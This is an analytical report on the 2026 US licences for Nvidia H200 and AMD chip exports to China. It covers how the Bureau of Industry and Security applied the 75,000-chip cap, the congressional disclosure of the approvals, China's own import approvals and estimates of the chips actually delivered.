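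Nanos and colleagues say public statistics account for at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, which need only a few hundred megawatts. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must therefore be based on earlier years or on the firm's private data. The trade figures are good evidence of extensive smuggling but weak evidence for the exact total, and they don't show which companies ended up with the chips.

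Rented chips are even harder to count, because the amounts that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rent abroad aren't public. A cap on H200s would be an inconvenience for a company that rents plenty of Blackwells abroad, but it could seriously limit one that needs to keep its data in China.

### Which companies would the cap restrict?

The cap would not directly affect a company that wants a few thousand chips. With 5,000 H200s, one fifteenth of the cap, a developer could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than four times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. A university or a small AI company could do a lot of useful work with that many chips.

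The cap would restrict companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can spend more than $2 billion on chips and have enough users or research to make use of them. With 150,000 H200s, roughly what each of them wanted, a 90-day run at 40% utilisation would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the cap, each company would have to halve the number of operations or extend the run to 180 days.

A three-month delay matters in a field where the best model changes several times a year. The loss can also be measured against the computing power used to train leading models, which grows fivefold a year and so doubles about every five months. By that measure, a company that loses half its chips falls about five months behind the trend. The effect on its models' quality would probably be smaller, because better training methods can make up for some of the missing computing power and the company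 has other chips.

### Does dividing the chips slow down the best models?

If China received 300,000 H200s and put them in one cluster, they could perform 9.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If four companies split them equally, each could do a training run of 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, but much of the work would be duplicated because each company would have to teach its model the same basic knowledge.

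*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, argues that progress depends on how much computing power is concentrated in a single project. It estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips better than the US did, it could catch up or even lead with a smaller total. On this view, a limit on each company is valuable even if it doesn't reduce the number of chips in China.

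But no Chinese company is known to have wanted 300,000 H200s for itself. Alibaba and ByteDance had asked for about twice as many chips as the cap would have allowed, so it would have cut the largest cluster they could build by about half, rather than by three quarters.

Chinese developers also share much of their work. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published model weights, so a rival can start from a finished model and use its own chips to improve it. Dividing the chips among companies is therefore less wasteful than it would be if four companies each trained a model from scratch.

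RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have more effect on a country's whole AI industry than on a single training run, which counts against the cap as a way to stop a particular model. A company can usually find enough chips for one important project by taking them from other work, but this leaves fewer for experiments, customers and the next project.

The calculations above fit RAND's argument. A company could train a very large model by using all 75,000 H200s, but it couldn't serve users on them for months. In January 2026, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models pointed to the far greater computing power of American labs (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026)). For a company in that position, the cap would probably slow progress on its best models a little by limiting experiments and training time. It would have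 a larger effect on how many people and businesses could use those models.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are about three months behind American ones by the most recent measurement, a smaller gap than we would expect if chips held Chinese companies back badly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with publicly available closed models on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

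The measured lag of open models depends on the date and the test. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

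None of these figures isolates the effect of chips. In Raschka's results, Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy the newest American chips without an export licence. Money, data, staff and training methods evidently matter enough to outweigh a large advantage in hardware.

Chinese developers may also have learned from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the work of finding good answers independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, this explanation leaves out the importance of training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model is trained and scored. Chinese labs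 can build environments that resemble the tests in a public index, and so keep up on those tests. Either method would let a company get a high score with fewer chips than the American developer needed.

The lag also covers only models that the public can use. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, and Chinese companies may have private models too. A chip shortage would probably show first in how many users a company can serve, which test scores don't measure.

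Even a perfect measure of the lag wouldn't show the effect of the H200 exports, because few licensed H200s had reached China by the summer of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developers could have used older Nvidia chips, rented ones or Chinese ones. Any later change in the lag will also be hard to attribute to chip exports. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If both take effect at the same time, the lag alone won't show how much of the change came from the loss of chips.

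## The licences granted in 2026 and how the 75,000 figure was applied

By 11 May 2026, ten weeks after Bloomberg reported the proposed cap, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. At least seven of the approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. But ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. The cap officials had discussed in March would have limited each company to 75,000 chips from the two suppliers combined.

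BIS marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped", so the figures cover what American companies were allowed to export, not what reached China.

### How the licences became public

The first account of the licences came from three unnamed people, who told Reuters in mid-May that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that Nvidia hadn't delivered any chips (carried by Aaj TV as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). The approved companies included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, according to Quartz (2026). They could order from Nvidia directly or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Two of the three people said the US licensing terms let each approved customer buy up to 75,000 chips.

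The story appeared on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing for his summit with Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wasn't on the original list of delegates, but Trump invited him and picked him up in Alaska on the way. BIS had already approved the exports by then, so Trump could have offered a higher limit but not the licences. Nvidia needed to get Xi's permission at the summit, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in April that the Chinese government "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips".

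BIS kept approving buyers after the summit. By mid-July its licences covered a broader group of Chinese companies (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). He also said the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of the H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

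The list was confidential because the Export Control Reform Act protects the details of licence applications. A committee's chair or senior minority member can ask for them. In *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), written for an earlier disclosure about Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it honours such requests. The law also lets a committee publish the information if keeping it secret would be against the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to do so, and its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released two documents. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

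The BIS tables in the release are dated 11 May and cover the period from December 2025. They exclude any licences BIS approved in the following six months, including those from July, so the number of chips licensed by publication was probably higher than 879,868.

### Who could buy how many

Mark (2026) reports in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* that the approvals covered 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names nine of the approved buyers, which account for all of the AMD chips and just under half of the Nvidia chips.

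| Supplier | Approved buyer | Parent group | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Alibaba Group | Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Nvidia | Beijing Bytedance Technology | ByteDance | 75,000 |
| Nvidia | Tencent Technology | Tencent | 75,000 |
| Nvidia | Baidu | Baidu | 43,000 |
| Nvidia | BYD | BYD | 4,000 |
| Nvidia | Other buyers | | 307,868 |
| AMD | Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | ByteDance | 75,000 |
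| AMD | Oriental Power Holdings | Tencent | 75,000 |
| AMD | Beijing DiDi | DiDi | 75,000 |
| AMD | Kuaishou | Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| **Total** | | | **879,868** |

If none of Nvidia's other approvals exceeded 75,000 chips, it would take at least five to reach 307,868. Adding the five named buyers makes at least ten, which agrees with what Reuters heard in May.

BIS approved DiDi, Kuaishou and Tencent for 75,000 chips each. DiDi runs a ride-hailing service, Kuaishou a short-video app, and Tencent the messaging app WeChat and one of China's largest cloud businesses. Companies this different are unlikely to have needed exactly the same number of chips, so 75,000 must have been a ceiling. BIS may have reduced larger requests to that number, or the exporters may have learned of the limit and applied for the maximum. Baidu, a search and AI company, and BYD, a carmaker, were approved for fewer,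 perhaps because they asked for fewer.

### How BIS seems to have counted

Neither BIS nor the committee is known to have published a rule that sets the limit at 75,000 or defines whom it covers. The approvals rule out the combined cap reported in March, because ByteDance and Tencent each had twice that allowance through wholly owned subsidiaries.

| Possible limit of 75,000 | Most that one group could buy | Fits the approvals? |
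|---|---|---|
| Per group, with both suppliers' chips counted together | 75,000 | No |
| Per group, from each supplier | 150,000 | Yes |
| Per legal entity | 75,000 for each subsidiary | Yes |
| Per licence | 75,000 for each licence | Yes |

A separate limit for each supplier is the most likely of the three possibilities that fit. Reuters's sources described a limit on each customer, who could buy directly or through a distributor. If the limit had applied only to each licence, a customer could have bought 75,000 chips from Nvidia and more from a distributor with its own licence.

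Alibaba's approvals also suggest that the limit was not applied per subsidiary. In March the company wanted more than 150,000 H200s, and it has many subsidiaries that could have applied for a second allowance. Yet AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reports committee figures that give Alibaba only 75,000 in total. Tencent's total of 150,000 is one allowance from each supplier. The conclusion about subsidiaries is still an inference, because Alibaba could have had a second application pending on 11 May, or BIS could have turned one down.

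Officials more probably dropped the idea of counting AMD's chips towards the same total, or never settled on it, than meant to apply the combined cap and missed the connection between the subsidiaries. They could have missed it, since neither "Zitiao" nor "Oriental Power" resembles its parent's name. But making that mistake twice would be surprising, because the January rule already requires BIS to look at a buyer's ultimate parent, and the ownership of a wholly owned subsidiary isn't hard to trace.

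In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips. None of the approvals reported from the May tables is that high. BIS could have raised the limit afterwards, but there is no published licence to confirm it.

### What separate allowances do to the cap

Counting each supplier separately more than doubles the computing power a company can buy. AMD's MI325X is about a third faster than the H200, so 75,000 MI325Xs do as much arithmetic as 99,000 H200s. ByteDance and Tencent could therefore each buy the equivalent of about 174,000 H200s.

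On paper, this is more than ByteDance could have got from the roughly 150,000 H200s it had wanted. Alibaba had wanted about as many H200s but was approved for less than half as much computing power as ByteDance. The published figures don't show whether Alibaba had also applied for AMD chips. If it hadn't, the difference came from the companies' choice of suppliers, not from US security concerns.

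Separate allowances would still make it difficult to build one very large training cluster. Nvidia's and AMD's chips use different software and interconnects, so a developer would struggle to train a single model on both at full speed. ByteDance's largest practical cluster would probably be its 75,000 MI325Xs, equivalent to 99,000 H200s. But ByteDance could easily serve some users on Nvidia chips and others on AMD. The cap, as BIS seems to have applied it, therefore limited the largest training runs more than the number of users a company could serve.

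It also allowed a higher total for China. Under a combined cap, ByteDance and Tencent would have been approved for 150,000 fewer chips between them, and the total would have been 729,868, or 17% lower. The longer list of buyers had a greater effect on the total. In March, a cap of 75,000 had seemed likely to keep China far below the reported total limit of one million chips, but by 11 May BIS had approved 88% of that number. Because the MI325X is faster than the H200, the approvals were equal to about 977,000 H200s.

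### Did the approvals fit the 50% ratio?

Under the 50% ratio in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, the 579,868 chips approved for Nvidia would require about 1.16 million H200s shipped to American users. The approvals were below the think tanks' estimates of Nvidia's ceiling, about 787,500 to 850,000 H200s, which left room for about 208,000 to 270,000 more as of 11 May.

AMD's 300,000 are harder to explain, because they would require 600,000 MI325Xs to have been shipped for use in the United States. AMD doesn't publish sales by model, but it has said that all its AI accelerators brought in more than $5 billion worldwide in 2024, the year it launched the MI325X. At an assumed price of $15,000, 600,000 MI325Xs would have cost $9 billion, and AMD released the chip's successor in mid-2025. It's possible, but seems unlikely, that American customers bought that many.

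The approvals may have complied with the rule anyway, because the ratio applies to chips exported and AMD hadn't exported any of these. If BIS checked each application against the exports made so far, which were zero, an application for 75,000 chips would need only 150,000 US shipments. That is a much more plausible number for AMD, and all four applications could pass. The ceiling would then limit AMD only once it began to deliver. If it had shipped 300,000 MI325Xs in the United States, it could have exported 150,000 to China, enough for two of its four customers.

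BIS could also have counted AMD's closely related chips as the same product, or approved some of the sales outside the ratio, which the January rule allows, though with a presumption of denial. Checking any of this requires AMD's certifications. The approvals do show that the number of chips licensed can't be used to measure how many the rule allowed AMD to sell.

### Requests and approvals

Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, nearly four times as many as BIS approved. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw this as a sign of restraint. He told CNBC, "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything they got willy nilly" (quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

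BIS approved one in four of the chips that companies requested, but that isn't good evidence that officials examined the buyers carefully, because a fixed ceiling would produce the same result without any examination. If a company asked for 300,000 chips, a limit of 75,000 would cut its request by three quarters even if nobody had looked into what the company did. The share of buyers that BIS turned down would be more informative. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, which implies that BIS denied some requests, but coverage of the release concentrated on the approvals.

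Some applications for the other 2.5 million chips may have been withdrawn or still pending on 11 May, rather than refused. Requests can also exceed real demand, because a buyer that expects to get less than it requests has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and a buyer with several suppliers can request the same chips from each.

BIS approved 225,000 Nvidia chips for the three largest buyers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. That was 56% of the about 400,000 H200s that the Chinese government had let them order in January. Including AMD chips, BIS approved 375,000, equal to 94% of the January figure. For these companies as a group, the 75,000 limit mostly replaced Nvidia chips with AMD ones.

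### How carefully did BIS review the applications?

By early March, Washington had approved only a small number of H200s for China, so BIS must have approved most of the Nvidia chips during the next ten weeks. The Information's three sources said that Kessler had pushed his staff to move faster on H200 sales. According to sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million lobbying campaign for sales to China and spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick, who runs the department that BIS belongs to.

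Nvidia gave a very different account. Its spokesperson, John Rizzo, said that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The dates don't support that timeline for the approvals in the tables. On 11 May, the January rule had been in force for less than four months, and Trump had announced the sales only five months earlier. Rizzo may have been counting the July licences, or the months before the announcement, when Nvidia was already asking to sell better chips to China.

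Ten weeks isn't an unreasonable time for a review, since the official limit is 90 days. The buyers were mostly well-known companies that US officials had been studying for years, and the chips were all of two types, so staff could have reused much of their work across applications. If The Information's sources are right, whether Kessler's staff felt free to reject applications is a bigger concern than how long the review took.

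BIS also pointed out that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", but consultation doesn't mean that the other agencies agreed. A department may have missed its 30-day deadline or lost the argument in committee. To judge the reviews, one would need to know what the Defense, Energy and State departments recommended in each case.

The committee found that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion (that the chips might end up with someone other than the approved buyer) as "low", which does suggest a superficial process. If the exporters supplied this rating, it came from companies that wanted the sale. If BIS staff supplied it, they gave the same rating to a carmaker that wanted 4,000 chips and a cloud company that would rent out 75,000 to customers the US can't check. Either way, the rating wouldn't have helped an official decide which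 applications needed a closer look.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". In July, he had pointed out that BIS had added no Chinese company to its export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The January rule bars companies on that list, so it screens out fewer buyers when BIS stops adding names.

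The Trump administration defended the policy after the release. The Commerce Department said it based its approach on the January rule, which required applicants to meet "significant additional national security-related requirements" before case-by-case review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Senators wanted to hear from Lutnick directly, and by early December he was due to answer their questions about the sales, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

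### The companies on the Pentagon list

The committee's most serious objection concerned Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four buyers are on the US defence department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they had approval for 272,000 chips.

| Company on the Pentagon list | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
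| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **272,000** | **30.9%** |

Chris McGuire, a former US official now at CFR, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China", and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. Companies on the list did account for over 30% of the chips approved, but BIS hadn't recorded any of those chips as sent. Chips later reached China in far smaller numbers, and the May tables can't show what share of them went to companies on the list.

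Bloomberg Law found that some of the buyers joined the Pentagon list only after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. If the other three all joined after their approvals, the companies already listed when BIS made its decisions accounted for 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total. But BIS would have had some warning, since Bloomberg had mentioned existing and planned designations in March.

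BIS didn't break its January rule by approving a company on the Pentagon's list. The rule excludes military end users, while the Pentagon uses a different and broader test for its list. A company can be listed for contributing to what the US calls military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. It may qualify through its links with a Chinese ministry, for example, without having sold anything to the military. The list's main legal effect is to limit whom the Pentagon itself may do business with.

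This defence is legally adequate but weak in practice. The licences depend on a promise that the chips won't serve China's military, and one part of the US government had concluded that these companies were connected to that military. BIS would normally want stronger evidence from such companies than from others, but the "low" diversion rating on every application suggests that it didn't ask for it.

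The Defense Department's role in the approvals is the biggest unknown. It had the chance to object to Tencent's approval, having put the company on the list itself. It may have objected and lost, agreed because of the conditions attached, or let the 30 days run out. If it agreed, it shares the blame that McGuire puts on the Commerce Department.

Refusing all four companies would have cut the total to 607,868 chips, but might have done little to keep chips from the Chinese military. Many of the military's AI suppliers are ordinary civilian firms, which can rent computing power from a company that isn't on the list. ByteDance, which isn't one of the four, had approval for as many chips as Tencent.

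### The alleged smuggling fronts

Mast also objected to two much smaller companies, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix. Nvidia's applications named them among the firms that could install the chips in Chinese data centres, according to Mark. The committee called them "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in its press release. Mast went further in his own remarks, calling both "fake companies".

A dishonest installer could send some of the servers elsewhere and report them as installed or faulty, because it handles them from their arrival in China until the buyer switches them on.

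The evidence against the two companies is suggestive but doesn't prove smuggling. According to Inquisitr, which cited CNBC, The New York Times found empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company answered CNBC's questions. Mast put his point about BIS conditionally, saying it would be a tremendous concern if "BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms". Being named in an application as a possible installer doesn't give a company a licence to buy, and none of the chips in the tables had shipped by 11 May.

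Nvidia said that its limited H200 shipments were legal and authorised by BIS, and AMD said that it complied with US export laws. Neither company explained in its statement how Maginfra and New Matrix came to be named in Nvidia's applications. As the exporter, Nvidia should have checked both companies before naming them. BIS also had a chance to check them when the applications arrived.

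## China's own limits and the chips delivered, January to October 2026

By 25 October 2026, Nvidia had probably sold Chinese customers between 70,000 and 120,000 H200s under its US licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved almost 580,000 by May. The Chinese government caused most of the gap by requiring its own approval and letting in only small batches.

### Two approvals for every sale

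Even when Nvidia had a US licence to send chips to China, each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that plans China's economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Like BIS, the commission decided case by case. Companies had to state how many chips they needed, why they needed them, and why a Chinese chip wouldn't be suitable.

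BIS was supposed to check that the chips wouldn't end up with China's military, while Chinese officials wanted to know whether the buyer could manage without them. A company that wanted H200s to run a popular chatbot might have satisfied BIS fairly easily, but Chinese officials preferred companies to use domestic chips for that kind of work.

A buyer could receive no more than the smallest of three numbers: what the US had licensed, what China had approved and what the company had ordered. Suppose a company ordered 150,000 H200s, had a US licence for 75,000 and got Chinese approval for 10,000. It could receive only 10,000, and raising or lowering the US limit by 25,000 would not change that.

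### From special cases to limited purchases

In mid-January, Chinese officials told some technology companies that the government would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, The Information reported. Later that month, the government approved orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for about 400,000 chips in total, according to MERICS. The approved orders averaged about 133,000 chips per company, well above the limit of 75,000 that US officials were discussing by March.

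Yet none of these chips had arrived by late February, and in April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China still hadn't let its companies buy them. The January approval must therefore have been provisional or come with conditions that kept the companies from using it.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that the H200 had yet to produce any revenue in China and that "we are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

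The Chinese government's position changed in July. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government was still working out how many, but the total might be less than 200,000. The original report relied on two unnamed people. The next day, Feng (2026) wrote in *Game-changer?* that a separate source had confirmed the plan to the South China Morning Post.

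A total of 200,000 would be half of what the government had approved in January. If Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek had split it equally, each would have received about 67,000, below the US limit, and the other licensed buyers would have received nothing. DeepSeek isn't among the buyers named from the BIS tables of 11 May, though it could be one of the unnamed buyers or have obtained a licence later. Without a US licence, it couldn't have bought the chips even with Chinese permission.

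The Straits Times pointed out that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China's whole quota of 200,000 H200s would have matched, on paper, about 88,000 Blackwell B200s, less than a quarter of the computing power of one such site.

In the second week of August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could again order products containing H200s. Each purchase still needed the commission's approval, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report.

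### Why China let in some chips but not many

Chinese AI developers were short of computing power, and The Information's sources said that soaring demand had helped change officials' minds. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. But officials feared that large imports of American chips would set back China's own chip industry, and they had cited possible cybersecurity risks, as they had with the H20 a year earlier.

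Analysts described the July decision as a "middle-ground solution". It would ease the shortage of chips for training the most advanced models and give Chinese designers time to catch up. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to give Chinese processors priority for inference.

This division makes technical sense because Huawei's unreliable software does the most damage when training a large model, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks. Inference needs only small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others can keep running. The division also suits Huawei commercially, because demand for inference grows with every new user. But it puts companies such as ByteDance at a disadvantage, because they can't use the H200's large, fast memory for inference, where it helps most.

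Huawei may not have needed protection in 2026. It couldn't meet demand at home, so a few hundred thousand more H200s would hardly have reduced its sales that year. The better argument for keeping the H200s out is that companies dependent on Nvidia's software would be harder to win over later, when Huawei had more chips to sell.

The security concern explains the policy least well. If officials believed that the H200 might contain a hidden way to spy on its users, they probably wouldn't want companies to train their most valuable models on it. A training cluster is easier to cut off from the internet than one that serves the public, so the concern may have partly influenced what the chips could be used for. But it can't explain the number of chips allowed, since a back door in 10,000 chips would be about as dangerous as one in 75,000.

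### What arrived, and when

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the quantity of chips delivered so far "trivial", according to Quaggin. He was counting both mainland China and Hong Kong, so no large shipment was waiting in Hong Kong at that point.

The first specific numbers came five weeks later. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks", and a few other companies could soon get similar amounts, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters summary of the same *Financial Times* report. One person told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each by early November, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

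A delivery of 10,000 chips is small compared with a licence for 75,000, but it still gives a developer significant computing power. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly nine times as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these reports. The first H200s shipped to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue, or less than $890 million, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). At $27,000 a chip, the price reported for Chinese orders in late 2025, that would be at most 33,000 chips, and the true number could be far lower.

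Sales rose sharply in the next quarter. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

| Date or period | Deliveries or sales |
|---|---|
| Late February | No chips |
| 14 July | A "very small quantity" to mainland China and Hong Kong |
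| Quarter to 26 July | Less than $890 million |
| Mid-August | About 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion |
| Early November | About 10,000 chips each to several internet companies |

The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia made from data centres that quarter. But over a full year, sales at that rate would come to $9.6 billion, close to the $10 billion that Bloomberg's analysts had predicted if Beijing allowed the chips in. In August, Nvidia had told investors that its forecast for the quarter assumed no data centre computing revenue from China. It may just have been cautious, but it evidently wasn't counting on the approvals even after the first chips had gone through.

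### How many chips does $2.4 billion buy?

Nvidia hasn't published the number of chips behind the $2.4 billion, so the estimate depends on the price per chip. The $27,000 reported in late 2025 is the best starting point because it is what Chinese companies expected to pay for large orders. Nvidia may have charged more once it knew it would have to pay a 25% tariff to bring the chips through the United States. If it passed on the whole tariff, the price would have been about $34,000.

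The other available prices are less suitable. Some large American customers could reportedly buy H200s for as little as $17,000 before the tariff. A university procurement result of 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $65,000 (EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*). The university was a small buyer purchasing through a chain of dealers during a shortage in China, and Nvidia would have received much less.

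| Price per chip | Where the price comes from | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | Lowest reported price for large US customers | 141,000 |
| $27,000 | Chinese orders in late 2025 | 89,000 |
| $34,000 | The same orders plus the 25% tariff | 71,000 |
| $65,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 37,000 |

The most likely range is therefore about 70,000 to 90,000 chips. With up to 33,000 more from the previous quarter, the total for the whole period is about 70,000 to 120,000, or 12% to 21% of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by 11 May.

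ByteDance's and Tencent's 20,000 chips can't account for all of the $2.4 billion, because Nvidia would have had to charge $120,000 for each. They might instead belong in the previous quarter, since at $27,000 each they would have cost $540 million, below that quarter's $890 million limit.

The Reuters account from November fits better. If five companies had received 10,000 chips each, 20,000 to 40,000 would still be unaccounted for. Some could have gone to smaller buyers, including universities, and some to distributors that hadn't yet passed them on. Nvidia could also have counted chips that Chinese companies bought for use in Hong Kong. Kress's figure covers licensed Hopper "products", which could include other hardware sold with the chips, so the number of H200s may be a little lower. The sales and the reported deliveries are at least compatible, and both are well below the 200,000 that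 China was said to be considering.

These figures leave out chips that reached China without a licence. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had come through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they didn't say how many.

### Why Hong Kong?

Chinese regulators told companies they could ship their H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong has its own customs border, so a chip installed in the city hasn't entered the mainland. To support domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, according to the *Financial Times* report.

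The arrangement keeps the mainland's data centres free for Chinese chips and lets officials loosen the rules for a few companies without opening the mainland market to everyone. It protects Huawei only partly, because a developer in Shenzhen can still use H200s in a Hong Kong data centre over a fast connection.

Hong Kong also suited US export controls, which treat it as part of China. BIS could therefore license H200s for a Chinese company's data centre there, whereas the same company would have faced a presumption of denial for a site in Malaysia. Hong Kong may have been the only large city that US licensing rules counted as part of China but Chinese customs treated as outside the mainland.

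But Hong Kong couldn't take many of the chips. It didn't have enough data centres, and there were worries about its power supply, according to Now Finance. If 75,000 H200s need about 100 megawatts, ten companies with that many each would need a gigawatt, which would add about a tenth to the city's peak demand of roughly 10 gigawatts.

People familiar with the matter hoped the central government would gradually relax its restrictions. Until it did, Hong Kong's building space and power supply set a second limit on how many chips could be sent there.

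### The unsold chips

In August, Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, held mainly for Chinese customers. In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. These are probably estimates of largely the same stock, although the August report doesn't give its location.

Chinese companies can't have paid for most of the 600,000 chips. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October. Nvidia or its partners must still have owned nearly all of them.

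The evidence that Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of unsold H200s is stronger than the evidence that they were all in Hong Kong. The 25% tariff on 600,000 H200s could be as much as $4 billion, a lot to pay for chips that Nvidia had no permission to deliver. The stock and the chips already sold would also exceed the 579,868 that BIS had approved for Nvidia by 11 May. Nvidia may have expected China to open up soon, and later licences could explain the excess.

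### Did each company have 75,000 chips or 100,000?

The *Financial Times* reported a limit of up to 100,000 H200s per company, while the BIS tables show 75,000. Both could be right, because BIS granted more licences between May, when the tables end, and August, when the newspaper's report appeared.

Adding AMD's chips doesn't explain the difference, because ByteDance and Tencent would then have had 150,000 each. The Hong Kong stock, if Reuters's number is right, suggests that BIS licensed more Nvidia chips after May. But BIS could have approved new companies at 75,000 each without raising any company's limit. The *Financial Times* figure could also be a mistake or a rough number from its sources.

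The difference between a limit of 75,000 chips per company and one of 100,000 would matter if companies could use their whole allowance. Ten companies would reach the reported total limit of one million at 100,000 chips each, but it would take fourteen at 75,000. The difference hardly matters for the 2026 deliveries, because 10,000 chips is 13% of the smaller allowance and 10% of the larger.

### Which limit was binding?

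In January and February 2026, BIS had licensed only a small number of H200s, and China wasn't letting in even those. Nvidia couldn't have delivered many chips unless both governments had eased their restrictions.

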